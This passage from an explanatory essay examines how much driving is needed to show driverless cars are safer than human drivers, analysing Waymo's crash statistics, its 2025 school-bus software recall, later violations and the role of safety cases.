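n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the cars' rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The required distance is 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 124 at the human rate and 99 at the cars' rate. The second figure typically varies by about 10 through chance, so a gap of 25 is large enough to detect. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

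Large improvements are easier to detect. If the cars' death rate were 80% below the human rate, detecting the difference would take about 580 million miles, based on an exact calculation. An improvement in the injury rate also takes less driving to detect, because injuries are more common than deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement.

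Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have since driven about 200 times as far, but they did so as a taxi service on public roads, so the conclusion about testing before release still holds.

### The older argument from aviation

Computer scientists had reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in one paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and another by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. They considered software whose failure could crash an aircraft, for which a common target is one failure in a billion hours. Their argument applies when testers learn the failure rate only by running the software and counting failures, when an hour of realistic testing takes an hour, and when testers can run only a limited number of copies. By the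 rule of three, the testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running continuously about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and taking a vote among their outputs. If their failures were independent, three programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But confirming independence at such low rates would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

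Littlewood and Strigini showed that a record without failures gives little assurance about the future. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t miles without a failure, the probability of driving another s miles without one is t / (t + s). A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death therefore has only an even chance of driving another 275 million without one. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to have driven 27 billion miles without a death.

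Cars are an easier case than aircraft because human driving, at 25 miles per hour, causes about one death per 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the aviation target. But the argument still applies to any developer who wants proof before release, unless one of its premises can be dropped, and each of the main replies drops one.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they drive it. Conservative Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the results of driving, while assuming as little as possible about what the engineers believe. Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that there is a probability θ that the cars' death rate is at or below a target ε. Many different beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the cars. If they meet the target, they only just meet it, and if they don't, they are only just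 worse than the human rate p, where clean driving is least likely to expose them. After n miles without a death, the probability that the cars are no worse than human drivers is then at least

θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)]

The table shows the distance needed to raise this probability to 95% if the target is a tenth of the human death rate:

| Initial probability that the cars meet the target | Miles needed without a death |
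|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Good prior evidence saves a lot of driving, but a sceptical assessor needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. The method also depends on somebody justifying the initial 90%, for example with design reviews and component tests. If that figure is too optimistic, so is the result. After a single death, the least favourable belief would be that cars meeting the target never kill anyone. The death would disprove that belief and leave no support for the claim, so the assessor would also have to state the lowest believable death rate.

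### Simulation and minor crashes

Simulation can test an hour of driving in less than an hour. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence if the simulated cars and people behave like real ones. But human crashes provide little evidence about mistakes that only software would make.

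Waymo has also used a simulated human to defend how one of its cars behaved in a real collision. In January 2026 the car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports the company's account that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Using its model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The comparison starts when the child appeared, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

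Researchers can also use frequent minor events to estimate rare severe ones, much as extreme-value forecasts use near-failures to estimate failures. If one injury crash in 100 is fatal, 1,000 injury crashes imply about ten fatal ones. This assumes that the ratio of minor to severe crashes is the same for driverless cars as for the drivers it was measured from, but Waymo's data suggest that it differs.

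### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The confidence intervals use those counts and treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
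|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

If Waymo's injury crashes had been as severe as those of human drivers, about ten of the 183 would have caused serious injury or death, whereas three actually did. Estimating the number of serious crashes from minor ones would have given too high a figure for Waymo, though it could give too low a figure for another system.

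One reason may be that Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169. Those made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human total.

### How Waymo matched the human rates

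The human rates come from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out motorways. Waymo weights the rate for each area by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4, but it would be 4 if they did half their driving downtown, as a taxi fleet might. If that fleet had three crashes per million miles, it would look worse than human drivers against the unweighted average of 2.4, even though they would crash more often on the same mix of roads.

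In the real data, human drivers' crash rates also differ greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. This correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

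Another mistake is to compare Waymo's crash rate with the number of human crashes per mile driven. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and the national mileage total includes the miles driven by all of them. In 2022, the US rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would overstate the crash rate of Waymo's cars relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

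### What the comparison leaves open

The results for an individual city are weak evidence when human drivers would have had few serious crashes over the same distance. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where about ten were expected, a count of zero is strong evidence that the cars are safer.

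Deaths cannot yet be compared, as Waymo itself says. It reports three crashes that caused serious injury or death, but not how many were fatal. The national death rate would imply about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison unless Waymo has had none. If its true death rate is 80% below the national one, Waymo will probably need about 580 million miles to show the difference. It drove roughly 50 million in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. The national rate is also a poor match because it includes motorways and country roads.

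Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo responds to the first objection by saying that the rates it uses for human drivers come from the same places. The comparison is therefore fair for those streets but provides little evidence about snow, country roads or motorways. Critics also say the cars have driven too little. Waymo replies that the reductions are large enough to be statistically significant, which is correct for injuries and airbag deployments.

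Other critics ask whether empty taxis explain the result, since a car without a driver has one fewer person to injure. Waymo replies convincingly that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. Waymo has a weaker answer to critics who want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. But the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, did compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven ones over 25 million miles, and found that Waymo's had 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo's own researchers designed most of this work, but the company publishes the data others need to repeat it.

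### Passing stopped school buses

Crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In many places, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. From September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while children could still be crossing. None of the cars hit anyone, so the incidents did not affect the figures above.

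Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo's software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the way, and move. The older features had been harmless until engineers changed another part of the system, much like the hidden bug in Claude's servers.

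Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus on 22 September. A television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a car passing a bus, according to Wessling (2025) in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single media report. It reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about 2 million a week. Meanwhile, cameras on school buses in Austin were recording more violations.

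In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in incidents involving stopped school buses and found the cause. The company installed a fix in all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the update, so there was less than one citation per million miles. This rate makes the fault look small because cars rarely meet a stopped school bus. Violations per encounter are a better measure of the danger to children.

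### Whether the fix held

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. Wessling reports that five came after Waymo had told the district the problem was fixed. In its letter, quoted by Government Technology, the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Blad reports that the count had reached 23 by late January and that violations continued after the recall.

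At least one of these later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who helps when the software is unsure, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, says that six vehicles passed the bus, which means five human drivers also did so. The November fix could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, even if it worked as designed.

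NHTSA later opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was examining happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Checking that claim, or whether the fix held, would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met as well as how many they passed. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If the figure were 3,000, ten weeks without a violation would put the rate below 1 in 10,000. But someone would have to check every encounter, because police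 cannot cite a violation that nobody records.

### Evidence from earlier software

Waymo's figures combine results from all the software releases since it began driving without a human at the wheel. A new release may handle some situations differently, so incident-free miles driven by earlier releases are only indirect evidence about its safety. The release with the school bus fault drove roughly 16 million miles before Waymo replaced it. Even if those miles included no deaths, the upper bound on that release's death rate would be about 17 times the national rate for human drivers.

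Suppose engineers knew that an old version caused 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, but one update in 100 raised the rate to 10. The average for a newly updated version would then be about 0.3. Driving the old version further would not reduce the additional risk, which comes entirely from the update. Past updates provide some evidence about that risk, but there are far fewer updates than miles. If 50 updates have gone out without introducing a serious fault, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the share of updates that introduce one.

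Comparing early results with later ones seldom shows whether a system has changed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million miles, compared with 0.67 in the latest data. The early rate is based on only about three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from roughly 0.09 to 1.2, so the two rates don't show whether Waymo's driving has become better, worse or neither.

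Waymo argues that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers often group different versions of a safety technology, such as automatic braking. Grouping releases is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of Waymo's service, but it cannot show that the latest release is safe. Waymo relies on separate checks before each release for that.

Safety evidence also becomes weaker when cars start driving in new conditions. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges a June recall that may affect 3,871 Waymo vehicles. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes motorways, so even a perfect record on city streets would have provided little evidence about this fault. Another recall in 2026 concerned cars that could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo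 restricted where and when its cars drove while it worked on a permanent fix.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Waymo's main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company divides up the hazards, sets criteria for acceptable performance, and checks the evidence against them before a release. These checks cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour and how the company runs the service.

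The following example shows how part of such an argument might look for school buses. It is an illustration, not Waymo's own safety case.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Experience in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a bus with active signals | Tests on real and simulated buses in varied light | One car stopped but had to ask a remote assistant |
| The car waits until the signals end | Simulated encounters before every release | The August release sometimes moved too soon |
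| Remote assistants answer correctly | Regular test questions with known answers | One assistant wrongly answered "No" |
| The company finds and corrects violations | Comparison of its own records with bus cameras | Violations continued after the November fix |

Driving data can support a claim in a safety case, as Waymo's low injury rate supports the claim that its cars avoid collisions. The data can also disprove a claim, and the company then has to correct the safety case as well as the software. Waymo uses its crash statistics to check the safety case after release, and does not claim that the statistics alone show the cars are safe enough. This is sensible, because a safety case can omit a particular hazard even when the average crash rate is low.

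The people who write a safety case usually want the product to go ahead, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for gaps. An outside reviewer can help by asking what would prove each claim wrong. The company can also decide in advance what it will do if a claim is proved wrong. For example, Waymo could commit to keeping its cars off the road during school journeys if violations exceeded a set number per 10,000 bus encounters, and to resuming only after the corrected software had completed enough encounters without a violation. Austin's school district was still asking for such a halt in January 2026, two months after the fix.
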